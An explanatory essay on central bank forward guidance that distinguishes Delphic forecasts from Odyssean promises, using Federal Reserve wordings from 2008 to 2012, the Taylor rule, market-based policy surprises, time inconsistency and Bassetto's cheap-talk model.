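# Delphic and Odyssean Forward Guidance: Telling a Forecast from a Promise

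## How central banks came to steer expectations with words

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about the likely or intended path of its policy interest rate. Central banks issue it because people's borrowing and spending depend partly on the interest rates they expect months or years ahead. The US Federal Reserve relied on it heavily from 2008, when it had cut its rate almost to zero and still wanted to stimulate the economy further. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, divided such statements into two kinds. Delphic guidance forecasts the economy and the bank's usual response to it without promising anything, while Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank to depart from its usual response later.

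The Federal Reserve dropped forward guidance from its policy statement in June 2026, at Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair, Daly reported in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh* (2026). At the same meeting, the Fed began a review of how it makes and communicates decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review as rates remain* (2026).

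### The policy rate and the policy rule

The Federal Reserve's policy rate is the federal funds rate, the interest rate that banks pay to borrow reserves from one another overnight. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range for it and issues a statement after each meeting. To keep the rate within that range, the Federal Reserve adjusts the interest it pays on banks' reserves, since a bank has little reason to lend to another bank for less. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, gave the range as 3¾ to 4 percent on 28 October 2026.

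Households do not borrow overnight. They take out mortgages and car loans, and firms borrow for years to build plants. An explainer for the general public, the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, traces the rates on these longer loans to what lenders expect of policy and the economy over the whole life of the loan. Simple arithmetic shows why. A lender with money to spare for two years can make one two-year loan, or lend overnight and renew each day. If lenders expect the overnight rate to average 0 percent in the first year and 2 percent in the second, the two-year loan should cost about 1 percent a year. Should the central bank persuade them that the rate will stay at 0 in the second year as well, the two-year rate falls to about 0, although today's policy rate has not moved. (Lenders also want some compensation for risk, so the arithmetic is only approximate.)

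Lenders can form such expectations because central banks behave with some regularity. Economists call the usual mapping from economic conditions to the interest rate a policy rule, or reaction function. The best-known example comes from the economist John Taylor, who showed in 1993 that a short equation fitted US policy from 1987 to 1992 fairly well. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* sets it out. With Taylor's own numbers filled in, it is:

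policy rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is the neutral interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below what it could produce with its resources fully employed. With inflation at 2 percent and no output gap, the formula gives a policy rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 3 percent, it gives 5.5 percent. In a bad recession, with inflation at 1 percent and an output gap of −6 percent, it gives −0.5 percent.

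Other rules weigh the same ingredients differently. One variant, which the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* lists as the balanced-approach rule, doubles the weight on the output gap, and the same recession then calls for −3.5 percent. FOMC members consult several such formulas and follow none of them mechanically. Outsiders can still predict the committee quite well with one. Campbell and his co-authors fitted a simple rule to forecasts and futures prices from 1996 to 2007, and found that the rate markets expected a year ahead typically differed from the rule's value by only about 9 basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

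### The lower bound

A central bank can do little with a prescription of −3.5 percent, because cash pays zero interest and lenders facing a rate much below zero would do better to hold currency. Some foreign central banks have managed modestly negative rates, but the FOMC treated a level just above zero as its floor, which economists call the lower bound. The committee cut its rate from 5¼ percent in mid-September 2007 to the lower bound in December 2008. Of the five rules that the Federal Reserve compares, four prescribed a rate below the bound in 2009. The fifth accounts for the bound by holding the rate there and then keeping it low for longer afterwards, to make up for the stimulus that the central bank could not supply at the time.

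The Federal Reserve had two tools left. It could buy long-term bonds, which raises their price and so lowers the interest rate they yield, and it bought about $3.7 trillion of them over six years. It could also talk about future rates. The tools overlap, because a central bank that buys bonds on a vast scale hints that it does not plan to raise rates soon. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, cite research in which the purchases lower borrowing costs mainly through that hint.

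### How markets reveal what they expect

Before February 1994, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) usually announced nothing after a meeting, and traders inferred its decision from the Federal Reserve's dealings in the money market the next morning. The committee began issuing statements that year and added language about future policy in May 1999. In August 2003 it wrote that it could maintain its easy policy "for a considerable period".

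Researchers can measure whether such phrases change expectations because traders bet on the federal funds rate. A federal funds futures contract pays out according to the average rate over a given calendar month, and its price is 100 minus that average. In the contract specification, CME Group's *30 Day Federal Funds*, a price of 92.75 represents a rate of 7.25 percent. The price of a contract for a future month therefore shows roughly what traders expect the rate to average in that month. Overnight index swaps provide similar information. One party pays a fixed rate and the other pays the average overnight rate over the term, so the fixed rate they agree on is close to the average they expect. Both prices can include a risk premium, but this matters less when researchers look only at price changes over a short period, as long as the premium holds steady.

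A policy surprise is the change in market-expected rates within a short window around a central bank announcement. *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates* (Kuttner, 2000) worked out how to extract the surprise in the current rate from the current month's futures contract. The contract covers the whole month, including days that have already passed, so its rate moves by less than the surprise. On 9 April 1992, for example, the FOMC cut its target from 4 to 3.75 percent. A completely unexpected cut would lower the rate for the 21 days left in the 30-day month, and so lower the monthly average by 25 × 21/30, or 17.5 basis points. Multiplying the move in the futures rate by 30/21 recovers the full 25. Kuttner estimated that 24 of the 25 basis points were a surprise.

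Across 42 changes in the target between 1989 and early 2000, Kuttner found that an unexpected rise of one percentage point went with a rise of about 61 basis points in the yield on two-year government notes. An expected rise of the same size had practically no effect on the day, because traders had already priced it in.

Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2004), in *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?*, narrowed the window for measuring the surprise from a day to half an hour, running from 10 minutes before the announcement to 20 minutes after. The events of 4 September 1992 show why. A very weak employment report came out at 8:30 that morning, traders immediately lowered their rate expectations, and the FOMC's cut became known three hours later. The surprise was −22 basis points when measured over the whole day but zero when measured around the announcement. A surprise can also go in the opposite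 direction from the decision. In June 2003 the committee cut its rate by a quarter of a point when many traders had expected half a point, so the cut counts as a tightening of 13 basis points.

On 28 January 2004 the FOMC left its rate unchanged, as traders expected, but replaced the phrase "considerable period" with a statement that it could be "patient". Traders concluded that rates would rise sooner. Two-year yields jumped 21 basis points and five-year yields 25 within half an hour, the biggest moves around any FOMC announcement in the 14 years of data. A measure based only on the current rate would show no surprise that day. Gürkaynak and his co-authors therefore split each surprise into a target factor, which captures the unexpected change in the current rate, and a path factor, which moves expected future rates and leaves the current rate unchanged. Most of what follows about forward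 guidance concerns the path factor.

### The wordings of 2008 to 2012

On 16 December 2008 the FOMC lowered its target rate to a range of 0 to ¼ percent and added, in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008), that "weak economic conditions" would probably justify keeping the rate very low "for some time". The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2009) of 18 March replaced "some time" with "an extended period" and dropped the word "weak". Warsh, then a committee member, voted for both statements. The March statement also announced purchases of up to $300 billion of Treasury securities and a further $750 billion of mortgage-backed securities, so the new phrase alone cannot explain the market's response that day.

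Neither phrase specified how long rates would stay low. The committee first named a date on 9 August 2011, when it wrote in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2011) that conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013". It also reported that growth had been "considerably slower" than it had expected, forecast a slower recovery and warned that downside risks had increased. Three members voted against the decision because they preferred to keep the phrase "an extended period". In a later account, the Federal Reserve (2012) described the date as a measured response to the worse outlook, and the expected path of rates as appropriate given most members' forecasts. On that account, the committee seems to have been applying its usual rule to a weaker economy. A later section covers how markets interpreted the date.

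On 25 January the Federal Reserve (2012) extended the date to "at least through late 2014", over the dissent of Jeffrey Lacker, who wanted no time period in the statement. On 13 September the Federal Reserve (2012) extended it again, to "at least through mid-2015". In January the committee had still justified low rates by idle resources and subdued inflation, but in September it left that justification out of the sentence and wrote that it expected easy policy to remain appropriate "for a considerable time after the economic recovery strengthens". Low rates in a strengthening economy are harder to explain as the ordinary response to weakness, though the committee still used the verb "expects".

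On 12 December, the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the dates with three conditions for keeping the near-zero range. The committee expected to keep the range at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6½ percent, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2½ percent, and longer-term inflation expectations remained well anchored. These were thresholds rather than triggers, because the committee did not commit to raising rates once unemployment fell to 6½ percent, and it listed other information it would consider. It also described the thresholds as consistent with its earlier dates, so the new wording was not meant to signal a change in policy. The committee dropped the thresholds in March 2014.

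### Good news or bad news

On the day of the "late 2014" statement, two news organisations reported it differently. CNNMoney's *Fed to keep rates low until 2014* (2012) opened with the economy, which was improving but not enough to warrant higher rates for at least two and a half more years. The same story also called the earlier mid-2013 date a "pledge". The Associated Press' *Fed to Keep Rates Low Through 2014* (2012) opened with the Federal Reserve going "further than ever" to assure people that they could borrow cheaply. Economists were divided as well. Campbell and his three co-authors wrote in 2012 that "late 2014" could be read as a credible promise, or as a description of what the committee's usual rule would give if forecasts of a sluggish economy came true. One of the four, Charles Evans, regularly attended FOMC meetings. They acknowledged that it was tempting to ask him, but worked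 from public information instead.

Taylor's formula shows how the same announcement of a zero policy rate in late 2014 could mean two different things. Suppose the committee privately expects inflation of 1 percent at that time and output 5 percent below potential. The formula then gives a rate of exactly zero, and the public learns from the announcement only that the committee foresees a long slump. A family that interprets it this way has reason to put off buying a house. Now suppose the committee expects inflation of 2 percent and output just 1 percent below potential. The formula gives 3.5 percent, so a rate of zero would be unusually generous for a nearly healthy economy, which is a reason to buy the house now. A futures contract for late 2014 would show the same expected rate in both cases.

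Lift-off, the first rate rise from the lower bound, came in December 2015, after every date the committee had named. That timing also leaves open whether the guidance was a promise or a forecast, because the committee could have waited that long whether it was keeping a promise or following its usual rule through a slow recovery.

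## Forecast, intention and promise: the two kinds defined

The terms Delphic and Odyssean come from Greek stories. The oracle at Delphi foretold the future without promising to do anything about it. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast beforehand. Campbell and colleagues (2012) defined Delphic guidance as any public forecast of the economy and of the central bank's "likely or intended" actions that does not commit the bank to a particular course. With Odyssean guidance, the bank commits itself to a course of action, giving up some freedom to respond to events in return for more spending now.

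Neither name fits perfectly. The oracle was famous for ambiguous answers, and the four economists added a footnote saying they did not have ambiguity in mind. A perfectly clear statement is still Delphic if the bank is only describing the future. The economist Charles Calomiris, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that Odysseus also devised the Trojan Horse. He wondered whether Evans was building one of his own by persuading markets and colleagues that the Federal Reserve had already made Odyssean commitments successfully.

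People can learn something new from a central bank's forecast because the bank may know more than they do about the economy and its own goals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the Fed's staff may be better at interpreting public data, so this advantage need not come from secret data.

### A rule plus announced deviations

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, a set of slides for a talk, reduced the distinction to one line:

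federal funds rate = g(economic conditions) + deviations from the rule

Here g is the policy rule, of which Taylor's formula is one example. They wrote "Delphic" beneath g and "Odyssean" beneath the deviations.

In their 2016 paper, Campbell and colleagues made this exact. Just before each meeting, the central bank has some information, part of which the public may lack. It applies its rule to that information and adds whatever deviations it has previously announced for that meeting. With meetings numbered t, and with simpler symbols than theirs:

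rate(t) = g(information(t)) + d₀(t) + d₁(t−1) + d₂(t−2) + … + d_M(t−M)

The subscript is the number of meetings' notice the bank gave. d₂(t−2) is a deviation the bank announced two meetings ago for today, d₀(t) is one it makes today without notice, and M is the longest notice it gives. The Odyssean part of today's statement is the list of new deviations for future meetings. The Delphic part reveals some of the bank's private information, so there is no Delphic part if the public already knows everything the bank knows.

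In the formula, a gloomy forecast lowers the expected rate through g, and a promise lowers it through the deviations. One announcement can do both. A promise also affects g, because low interest rates should strengthen the economy and so raise the rate the rule prescribes. If a promised deviation of −2.5 points raises the rule's value by half a point, the expected rate falls by only 2 points.

The formula has no term for whether the bank will later want to abandon a deviation, or for what would stop it. In the 2016 version, everyone knows that the bank will do what it has announced. When Campbell and colleagues used a similar formula in 2012 to measure guidance, they counted an announced change in the Fed's short-run goals "with or without" an Odyssean commitment. In the discussion of that paper, the economist Benjamin Friedman objected to pairing forecasts with the rule and commitments with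 the deviations, noting that a central bank can also merely forecast that it will deviate.

### Departure, temptation and binding

The formula matches the story of Odysseus only if the policy rule describes what the central bank truly prefers. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, the Chicago Fed text of Evans's talk, makes this assumption explicitly. If the bank announces a rate of zero for a time when its rule will call for 3 percent, it is announcing a departure from the rule. On this assumption, it will prefer 3 percent when the time comes, so it will be tempted to renege. The announcement will therefore move expectations only if people believe that something binds the bank to it.

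Departure, temptation and binding can occur separately if the rule does not fully capture the bank's preferences, though people often treat them as the same thing when they speak of a promise.

A bank can depart from its rule without later being tempted to return to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, traders expected the Fed to set its rate in the following quarter about 85 basis points below the level implied by the rule that Campbell and colleagues estimated. The emergency gave the Fed a reason for lower rates that the rule did not include, and the Fed did not need to commit itself in advance to act on that reason. The economist David Romer raised a similar case at the discussion. In the 1980s, the Fed sometimes set policy with the exchange rate in mind, under international accords. Romer distinguished departing from usual conduct to pursue an additional goal, as the Fed did then,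 from departing because of an earlier commitment.

A central bank can also bind itself without departing from its usual behaviour. It has little more than its reputation to bind it, and Calomiris argued that reputation works only if outsiders can tell when the bank has broken its word. He accepted that a proposal by Evans would meet this standard. Under the proposal, the Fed would keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent. But Michael Woodford, whose work with Gauti Eggertsson had made the theoretical case for promising low rates, noted that the proposal takes no account of how far inflation has already fallen short of its target. In their simple model, it would keep rates low no longer than an ordinary inflation target would, so if that model is right, the Fed would have publicly bound itself to something close to its usual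 behaviour. Woodford still considered the proposal better than naming a date.

No central bank can bind itself completely. Andrew Levin, another participant, said perfect commitment would require a policymaker who has complete authority, lives forever and enjoys everyone's trust. He thought the Fed could not commit itself for more than a few years, because American presidents appoint its chair and many of the people who vote on interest rates.

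### Where a statement of intention belongs

Philosophers of language in the tradition of J. L. Austin and John Searle classify utterances by what the speaker does in making them. Asserting something means vouching for its truth, whereas promising means taking on an obligation to another person. "It will rain by six" and "I will be home by six" have much the same grammar, but a forecaster whose rain doesn't come is merely mistaken, while a person who comes home at eight may have let somebody down.

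A bare statement of intention falls between a forecast and a promise. A man who says "I plan to be home by six" is asserting that he currently has a plan. If he has no such plan, his statement is false. If he has one and later changes his mind, his statement was still true and he has broken no promise, although someone who relied on it may be annoyed.

Central banks make many statements of this kind because they forecast something they control. The FOMC chooses the interest rate it predicts, whereas a weather service does not control the rain. On the day of the "late 2014" statement, a reporter asked Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, how confident he was in forecasts three years ahead. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2012), he replied that the ability to forecast that far ahead was very limited, but that the committee still had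 to make "a best guess, a provisional plan", as a firm does before it invests. Bernanke used the two phrases as if they were interchangeable, although a best guess is a forecast and a provisional plan is an intention.

The 2012 paper's definition of Delphic guidance includes actions that are "likely or intended". The definition on the slides is narrower and covers only forecasts of the economic outlook and the bank's *typical* policy. If a central bank says it currently intends to do something unusual, without committing to it, the statement is neither Delphic nor Odyssean under the slides' definitions. Under the paper's definition it is Delphic, which seems the better choice because the bank remains free to change its mind.

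A promise with conditions is still a promise, although central bankers sometimes talk as if it were only a forecast. Bernanke said at the same press conference that nobody should regard the policymakers' individual rate projections as "unconditional pledges", because they would revise them as the economy changed. That rules out an unconditional pledge, but not a conditional one such as "I'll drive you to the airport if the car starts". Woodford said of his own work with Eggertsson that they had never recommended promising zero rates until a fixed date. They wanted central banks to commit to a different way of conducting policy, under which the date of lift-off would depend on how the economy developed. Such a promise has many conditions, but when they are met, it still obliges the bank to keep rates low at a time when it would rather raise them.

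### Four hard cases

| Statement | Does it depart from the usual rule? | Will the bank be tempted to renege? | Does anything bind the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least through late 2014" | Perhaps, depending on the rule | Only if the rule calls for higher rates before then | Weakly |
| A promise to follow the usual rule | No | Only if the bank would prefer to break the rule | Its reputation, if outsiders can check |
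| An announced change in the rule | Yes, from the old rule | Not if the bank's preferences have really changed | Not by the announcement alone |
| A forecast that is costly to abandon | Not when the bank publishes it | Yes, if the outlook changes | Yes, the cost of backing down |

The committee worded "late 2014" as a forecast, writing that it "currently anticipates" that economic conditions "are likely to warrant" very low rates. Calomiris argued that the Fed could start raising rates in late 2013 without contradicting anything it had said, if its members had changed their view of the economy by then. Woodford observed that the committee never indicated that it had decided to change its policy rule, and quoted that day's New York Times headline, "Fed Signals That a Full Recovery Is Years Away."

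In projections that the Federal Reserve released with the statement, six of the 17 policymakers thought that the first rate rise should come in 2012 or 2013, five chose 2014 and six chose 2015 or 2016. Bernanke explained that the "late 2014" language in effect reflected these judgments. Eleven of the 17 expected that the appropriate rate at the end of 2014 would be 1 percent or less. So the date seems to have summarised what most of them thought would be suitable, given their forecasts, which also suggests that it was not a promise.

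It is harder to say whether near-zero rates in late 2014 would have departed from the usual rule, but the policymakers' forecasts allow a rough check. Most of them expected unemployment of 6.7 to 7.6 percent at the end of 2014, compared with a normal long-run rate of 5.2 to 6.0 percent, and inflation of about 1½ to 2 percent. If we take the middle of each range and use the common rule of thumb that each extra point of unemployment goes with about two points of lost output, the output gap is about −3 percent. Taylor's formula then gives a policy rate of about 2 percent, while the balanced-approach rule, which puts double the weight on the output gap, gives about 0.5 percent. The committee was therefore announcing a policy much looser than Taylor's formula implied but close to what the balanced-approach rule implied.

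Analysts at the time had the same difficulty, because no one can precisely measure a departure from a rule that the committee has never specified. The Greek bank Eurobank estimated that the Fed, if it responded to its own forecasts in the usual way, would start raising rates at the end of 2013 or the beginning of 2014. That would make "late 2014" a departure of less than a year. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, recalled that the committee used to look at as many as a dozen versions of Taylor's rule, whose prescriptions often differed by up to 150 basis points when the committee was usually debating a move of 25.

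There is slight evidence that "late 2014" bound the Fed. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, surveyed 100 market participants and found that 98 understood the guidance as a forecast. Eric Swanson, one of the economists who devised the path factor, nevertheless thought that the guidance involved some commitment. He said the press and others widely agreed that the Fed would now find it harder to raise rates than if it had never issued the guidance. Meyer and Swanson could both have been right, because people can hear a forecast and still expect its author to be reluctant to withdraw it. "Late 2014" looks like a forecast combined with an intention. It may have departed from the usual rule, and the Fed would have kept to it more to avoid embarrassment than to honor any promise.

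A promise to follow the usual rule seems to add nothing. Friedman called it illogical to commit to the systematic part of policy, and he was right if the bank prefers that rule anyway. Campbell (2013), in *Odyssean forward guidance in monetary policy*, similarly concluded that when a central bank cannot commit itself, the public will believe only guidance that describes what the bank will think best when the time comes. He classed such descriptions as Delphic.

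Central banks make promises about their ordinary conduct, however, and some are hard to keep. A bank that has always aimed for 2 percent inflation may be tempted, in a weak year, to let inflation rise to support jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a bank that gives in each time ends up with higher inflation. Robert Hall argued at the discussion that central banks had since worked to avoid this, and so had shown that they can commit. A pledge to keep inflation at its usual target binds the bank against temptation but does not depart from its ordinary conduct, so the formula would record a deviation of zero. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the pledge from conduct alone. Campbell and colleagues found that markets' rate expectations before 2007 stayed close to a simple rule, and wrote that this result need not reflect an Odyssean commitment but was observationally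 equivalent to one.

A central bank that announces a change in its rule may only be revealing what it now wants. Meyer thought the Fed had done this in the recent episode, surprising markets by giving more weight to unemployment, relative to inflation, than it used to. Calomiris suggested that guidance might also reveal what policymakers believed about the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation. He noted that after a deep recession nobody could say with confidence whether that rate was 5 percent or 7 percent. In either case, the Fed would keep interest rates low for longer than its old rule implied, without committing itself to do so and with no reason to regret it.

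This is Delphic under the 2012 definition, which allows a forecast to draw on the bank's "own policy goals". But a researcher who applies the old rule to the new policy will see a series of deviations and may mistake them for promises. Swanson complained that the paper's method labelled everything not Delphic as Odyssean by default.

The last case is a forecast that becomes hard to abandon once the bank has published it. Policymakers and researchers still disagree about the main example. In August 2003 the FOMC wrote that it could keep policy easy "for a considerable period" and gave the risk of very low inflation as its reason, so Campbell and colleagues read the phrase as Delphic. Refet Gürkaynak believed instead that the Fed kept rates so low in the following years because it had committed itself, or saw that others thought it had, and would have risked its credibility by raising them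 sooner.

If Gürkaynak was right about what others thought, the committee may have written the words of 2003 as a forecast and later become bound by them. It would then have been in the same position as a bank that had made a promise, facing a penalty for leaving a rate path it might no longer prefer. But unlike Odysseus, who asked to be tied to the mast, a committee that publishes a forecast may never have wanted to be bound.

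### Wider and looser uses

In *The Future of Odyssean and Delphic Guidance*, Evans (2017) himself later went "a bit beyond narrow, technical definitions" of both terms. He treats communication as Delphic when it takes place within a well-understood framework, in which the public already knows how the bank will respond to most developments. Communication is Odyssean when events expose the weaknesses of that framework. The bank then has to take actions that people understand less well, and may have to make entirely new commitments about its future behaviour. The distinction therefore depends less on whether the bank is forecasting or promising than on how familiar its approach is to the public.

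Evans's main example was a policy he had proposed to the FOMC in 2010. The Fed would hold its rate at zero until prices had returned to the path they would have followed with steady 2 percent inflation. If inflation ran at 1 percent for three years, for instance, prices would be about 3 percent below that path, and catching up might take three years of 3 percent inflation. The proposal gained no support. Evans thought the public might have mistaken it for a permanent increase in the inflation target, and that explaining it during a crisis would have been too hard. In 2017 Bernanke proposed something similar, to be adopted in calm times and used the next time rates fell to zero. If the Fed did this, Evans said, the policy would be "essentially Delphic instead of Odyssean", because the public would know its outline in advance and the Fed would only have to announce the technical details.

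Announcing the policy in advance would make it easier to understand. But in the years of 3 percent inflation, a central bank that prefers 2 percent would still be tempted to stop early, so it would still need something to hold it to the plan. Under the 2012 definitions, a bank that adopts such a policy in calm times is still making an Odyssean promise, just earlier.

Evans also revised his account of how people interpreted the dates. The 2012 paper stated that most market analysis seemed to interpret them as Delphic. In 2017 Evans said that although the mid-2013 date was nominally conditional on the economy, people mainly inferred that the Fed had bound itself to the mast. He offered no new evidence for this, so the earlier account seems safer, since it at least agrees with Meyer's survey.

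Other writers keep only the idea of commitment. Treasury & Risk's *Fed Says Rate Low Til Late 2014* (2012) called the mid-2013 date the Fed's "previous pledge", and Eurobank called both dates a "conditional commitment" while trying to work out how far they departed from the Fed's normal response. A more recent post, Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review*, says Odyssean guidance includes "some commitment" to a future path for interest rates or for the central bank's bond holdings. The post does not require that the path differ from what the bank would normally do, and it treats commitment as a matter of degree. It also says the phrase "extended period" was designed to imply a commitment to keep rates low for some time, although the FOMC introduced the phrase in 2009 with the words "anticipates" and "likely".

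## Why neither incentives nor words reveal which kind is meant

A central bank in a deep slump has good reason to promise low interest rates for longer than its usual rule would allow, and good reason to break that promise afterwards. Listeners who know this must decide how far to believe the bank, and often must first decide whether it has made a promise.

### The temptation to renege

Paul Krugman argued for such promises in 1998, using a simple model. In *The Princeton School and the Zero Lower Bound*, Sumner (2021) describes this model as the basis of much later thinking on the subject. At the lower bound the bank cannot cut today's rate, but it can change what people expect of the recovery. If they expect rates to stay at zero even after the economy recovers, they will expect a boom and somewhat higher inflation. Borrowing then looks cheaper once they allow for inflation, and firms have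 a reason to invest before the boom arrives.

Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. They found that a credible commitment to the right "history-dependent" policy could undo most of the damage from the lower bound. Under such a policy, the bank keeps rates low during the recovery because the slump was bad, even though current conditions no longer justify it. If people instead expect the bank to consider only present and future conditions, even unconventional asset purchases achieve nothing in this model.

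Some invented numbers show where the difficulty lies. Suppose that output in the slump will be 4 percent below potential, and that the bank can promise a boom of b percent afterwards. Each point of boom that people expect raises output in the slump by one point, so slump output is −4 + b. The bank dislikes output on either side of potential, and large gaps hurt disproportionately, so we can measure its loss by squaring the gap in each period and adding the two:

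loss = (b − 4)² + b²

| Promised boom (b) | Loss in the slump | Loss in the boom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The best promise is a boom of 2 percent, which halves the loss from 16 to 8. But once the slump is over, the bank can't change how bad it was. Only the b² part of the loss is still to come, and the bank can reduce that to zero by raising rates on time to prevent the boom. If people believed the promise and the bank then breaks it, the total loss is only 4.

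The plan is best when the bank announces it, but the bank will prefer to abandon it when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. It can arise even if the bank fully intended to deliver the boom and has learned nothing new about the economy since. Woodford (2013), in *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks*, compares this with the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described, except that after a slump the bank is tempted to be less expansionary than it wanted people to expect, rather than more.

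A listener who can do this arithmetic will expect no boom. Slump output then stays at −4 and the loss is 16, just as if the bank had said nothing. If the bank keeps its promise anyway, its loss rises to 20, because the boom adds to the loss without having eased the slump. If people instead give the promise a 50 percent chance, they expect a boom of 1 percent on average, so slump output is −3. The bank's loss is then 13 if it keeps its word and 9 if it doesn't. Reneging lowers the loss by 4 whatever chance people gave the promise.

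Something therefore has to penalize the bank for breaking its promise. In this example, the bank lowers its loss by b² when it breaks the promise, so if the damage to its reputation would add 1 to its loss, people can believe a promise of a 1 percent boom but nothing larger. With that promise, the bank's loss is 10. The best promise is credible only if the damage would add at least 4.

Woodford thinks the most practical way to deter a bank from breaking its commitment is for the bank to state it publicly, so clearly that policymakers would be embarrassed to ignore it later. Eggertsson and Woodford add in *Optimal Monetary Policy in a Liquidity Trap* that other central bank actions may help make a commitment credible. For instance, if a central bank has bought a lot of long-term bonds, their value will fall when it raises rates, which may give it a reason to wait. Woodford also warns that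 a bank can't make people believe whatever forecast it likes just by announcing it. If it could, it could enjoy the benefits of a promised boom during the slump and then skip the boom, which he says "would be magic indeed".

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, may have run into this problem in 2009. On 21 April it cut its rate to 0.5 percent and published a forecast that the rate would stay there until the beginning of 2011. Traders had expected the rate to be rising by early 2010, and after the announcement they expected it to be higher still. Woodford thinks this was partly because they had hoped for a larger cut and now concluded that the Riksbank would go no lower. They also seem to have disregarded its forecast for the period up to 2011. Lars Svensson, then a deputy governor, looked at surveys of their forecasts and found no sign that they were more optimistic about the economy than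 the bank was, which could also have explained their expectations. He concluded that they did not accept the bank's forecast of its own rate decisions.

Woodford suggests that the traders may have doubted the Riksbank's date for raising rates because they understood how it made decisions. According to the bank's official description of its methods, its board chose the best path for rates afresh at every meeting, and the published path was "a forecast, not a promise". A board that works like this has no reason to keep rates low once a slump has ended. In July 2009 the Riksbank cut its rate again, to 0.25 percent, but now expected to keep it low only until autumn 2010, so the traders who had doubted the earlier date turned out to be right. This is one episode with several possible explanations, and Woodford offers his as a conjecture.

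### What an announcement can add

Krugman, Eggertsson and Woodford showed what a promise could achieve if people believed it. Their models implicitly assume, as Campbell and colleagues pointed out in 2016, that policymakers can steer people towards any expectations that would be consistent with what then happens. Bassetto (2019) dropped this assumption in *Forward Guidance* and asked what the announcement itself contributes.

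Bassetto, an economist at the Chicago Fed, treated guidance as cheap talk, meaning messages that can be sent without penalty and do not restrict what the sender can do later. This describes the FOMC quite well, since it still met eight times a year while its guidance was in force and could have voted to raise rates at any of those meetings.

For simplicity, Bassetto used an older model with no lower bound, in which the temptation is to create surprise inflation. The bank and the public play the same game over and over. In each round, the bank may send a message, households then form their expectations of inflation, and finally the bank chooses inflation. When both sides know the same things about the economy, output follows this rule:

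output = potential output + λ × (inflation − expected inflation)

The number λ measures how strongly surprise inflation stimulates the economy. The bank wants output somewhat above potential, so it is always tempted to produce more inflation than people expect.

In one of Bassetto's examples, the bank's inflation target is 2 percent. If households assumed that the bank would give in to temptation every time, inflation would be more than 40 percent, a deliberately extreme figure. Bassetto describes two ways of avoiding this. In one, the bank announces 2 percent, and households believe its announcements until it breaks one. In the other, the bank announces nothing, and households expect 2 percent until it fails to deliver it. In both cases, a single lapse would make households expect the high inflation forever, so the bank resists temptation and inflation is 2 percent.

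Bassetto proved that this holds generally. If the bank and the public have the same information, the game can sustain the same outcomes with or without messages. Households can always ignore what the bank says, so allowing messages never rules anything out. And since the bank knows nothing that households don't, its messages can only help everybody settle on the same expectations. Any random event that everyone can see, such as a public coin toss, could do that equally well.

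In the slump example, this would mean that everyone will expect a boom of 2 percent without being told, if they know that it is the best plan and that the bank cares enough about its reputation to carry it out. If the bank doesn't care enough, telling them won't help. Duarte (2019) reports in *Comment on "Forward guidance"* that adding a lower bound to the model leaves its main conclusions unchanged.

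The result seems right, but it only concerns which outcomes are possible. Bassetto says that his model does not explain how people settle on one outcome out of many. At the end of 2008, few Americans had experienced a policy rate near zero, so they had no established custom to rely on. An announcement could have mattered a great deal in practice by directing everyone to the same expectation, even if in theory they could have reached it without one.

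Talk can achieve more when the bank knows something that the public does not. If it has better information about the economy, it usually does best to share that information directly, because its planned interest rate is only an indirect clue. If it instead knows its own preferences or beliefs better than outsiders do, a statement about future policy gives households exactly the information they need, because they care about those preferences and beliefs only as a way to predict policy.

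Bassetto's main numerical example shows how much a bank can credibly say. Its inflation target in each round is 1.5, 1.75 or 2.5 percent, with equal chances, and only the bank knows which. A bank with a target of 1.75 percent would like households to think it was 1.5, because it could then surprise them with higher inflation and raise output. The prospect of losing their trust in later rounds keeps it honest, so what it can credibly say depends on its discount factor, the weight it puts on the next round relative to the current one. Above 0.157, the bank announces its target truthfully and meets it. Between 0.145 and 0.154, it does best to say only whether the target is 2.5 percent or one of the two lower figures. Below 0.145, it does best to reveal nothing. Households could still believe informative announcements at most of these lower values, but only if the bank accepted higher inflation,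 which would hurt it more than the announcements would help.

These thresholds are very low, so in this example even a very impatient bank tells the truth. However, Bassetto chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that households learn by the start of the next round what the bank knew, so they catch every lie almost immediately. People listening to a promise about the end of a slump may have to wait years to catch one.

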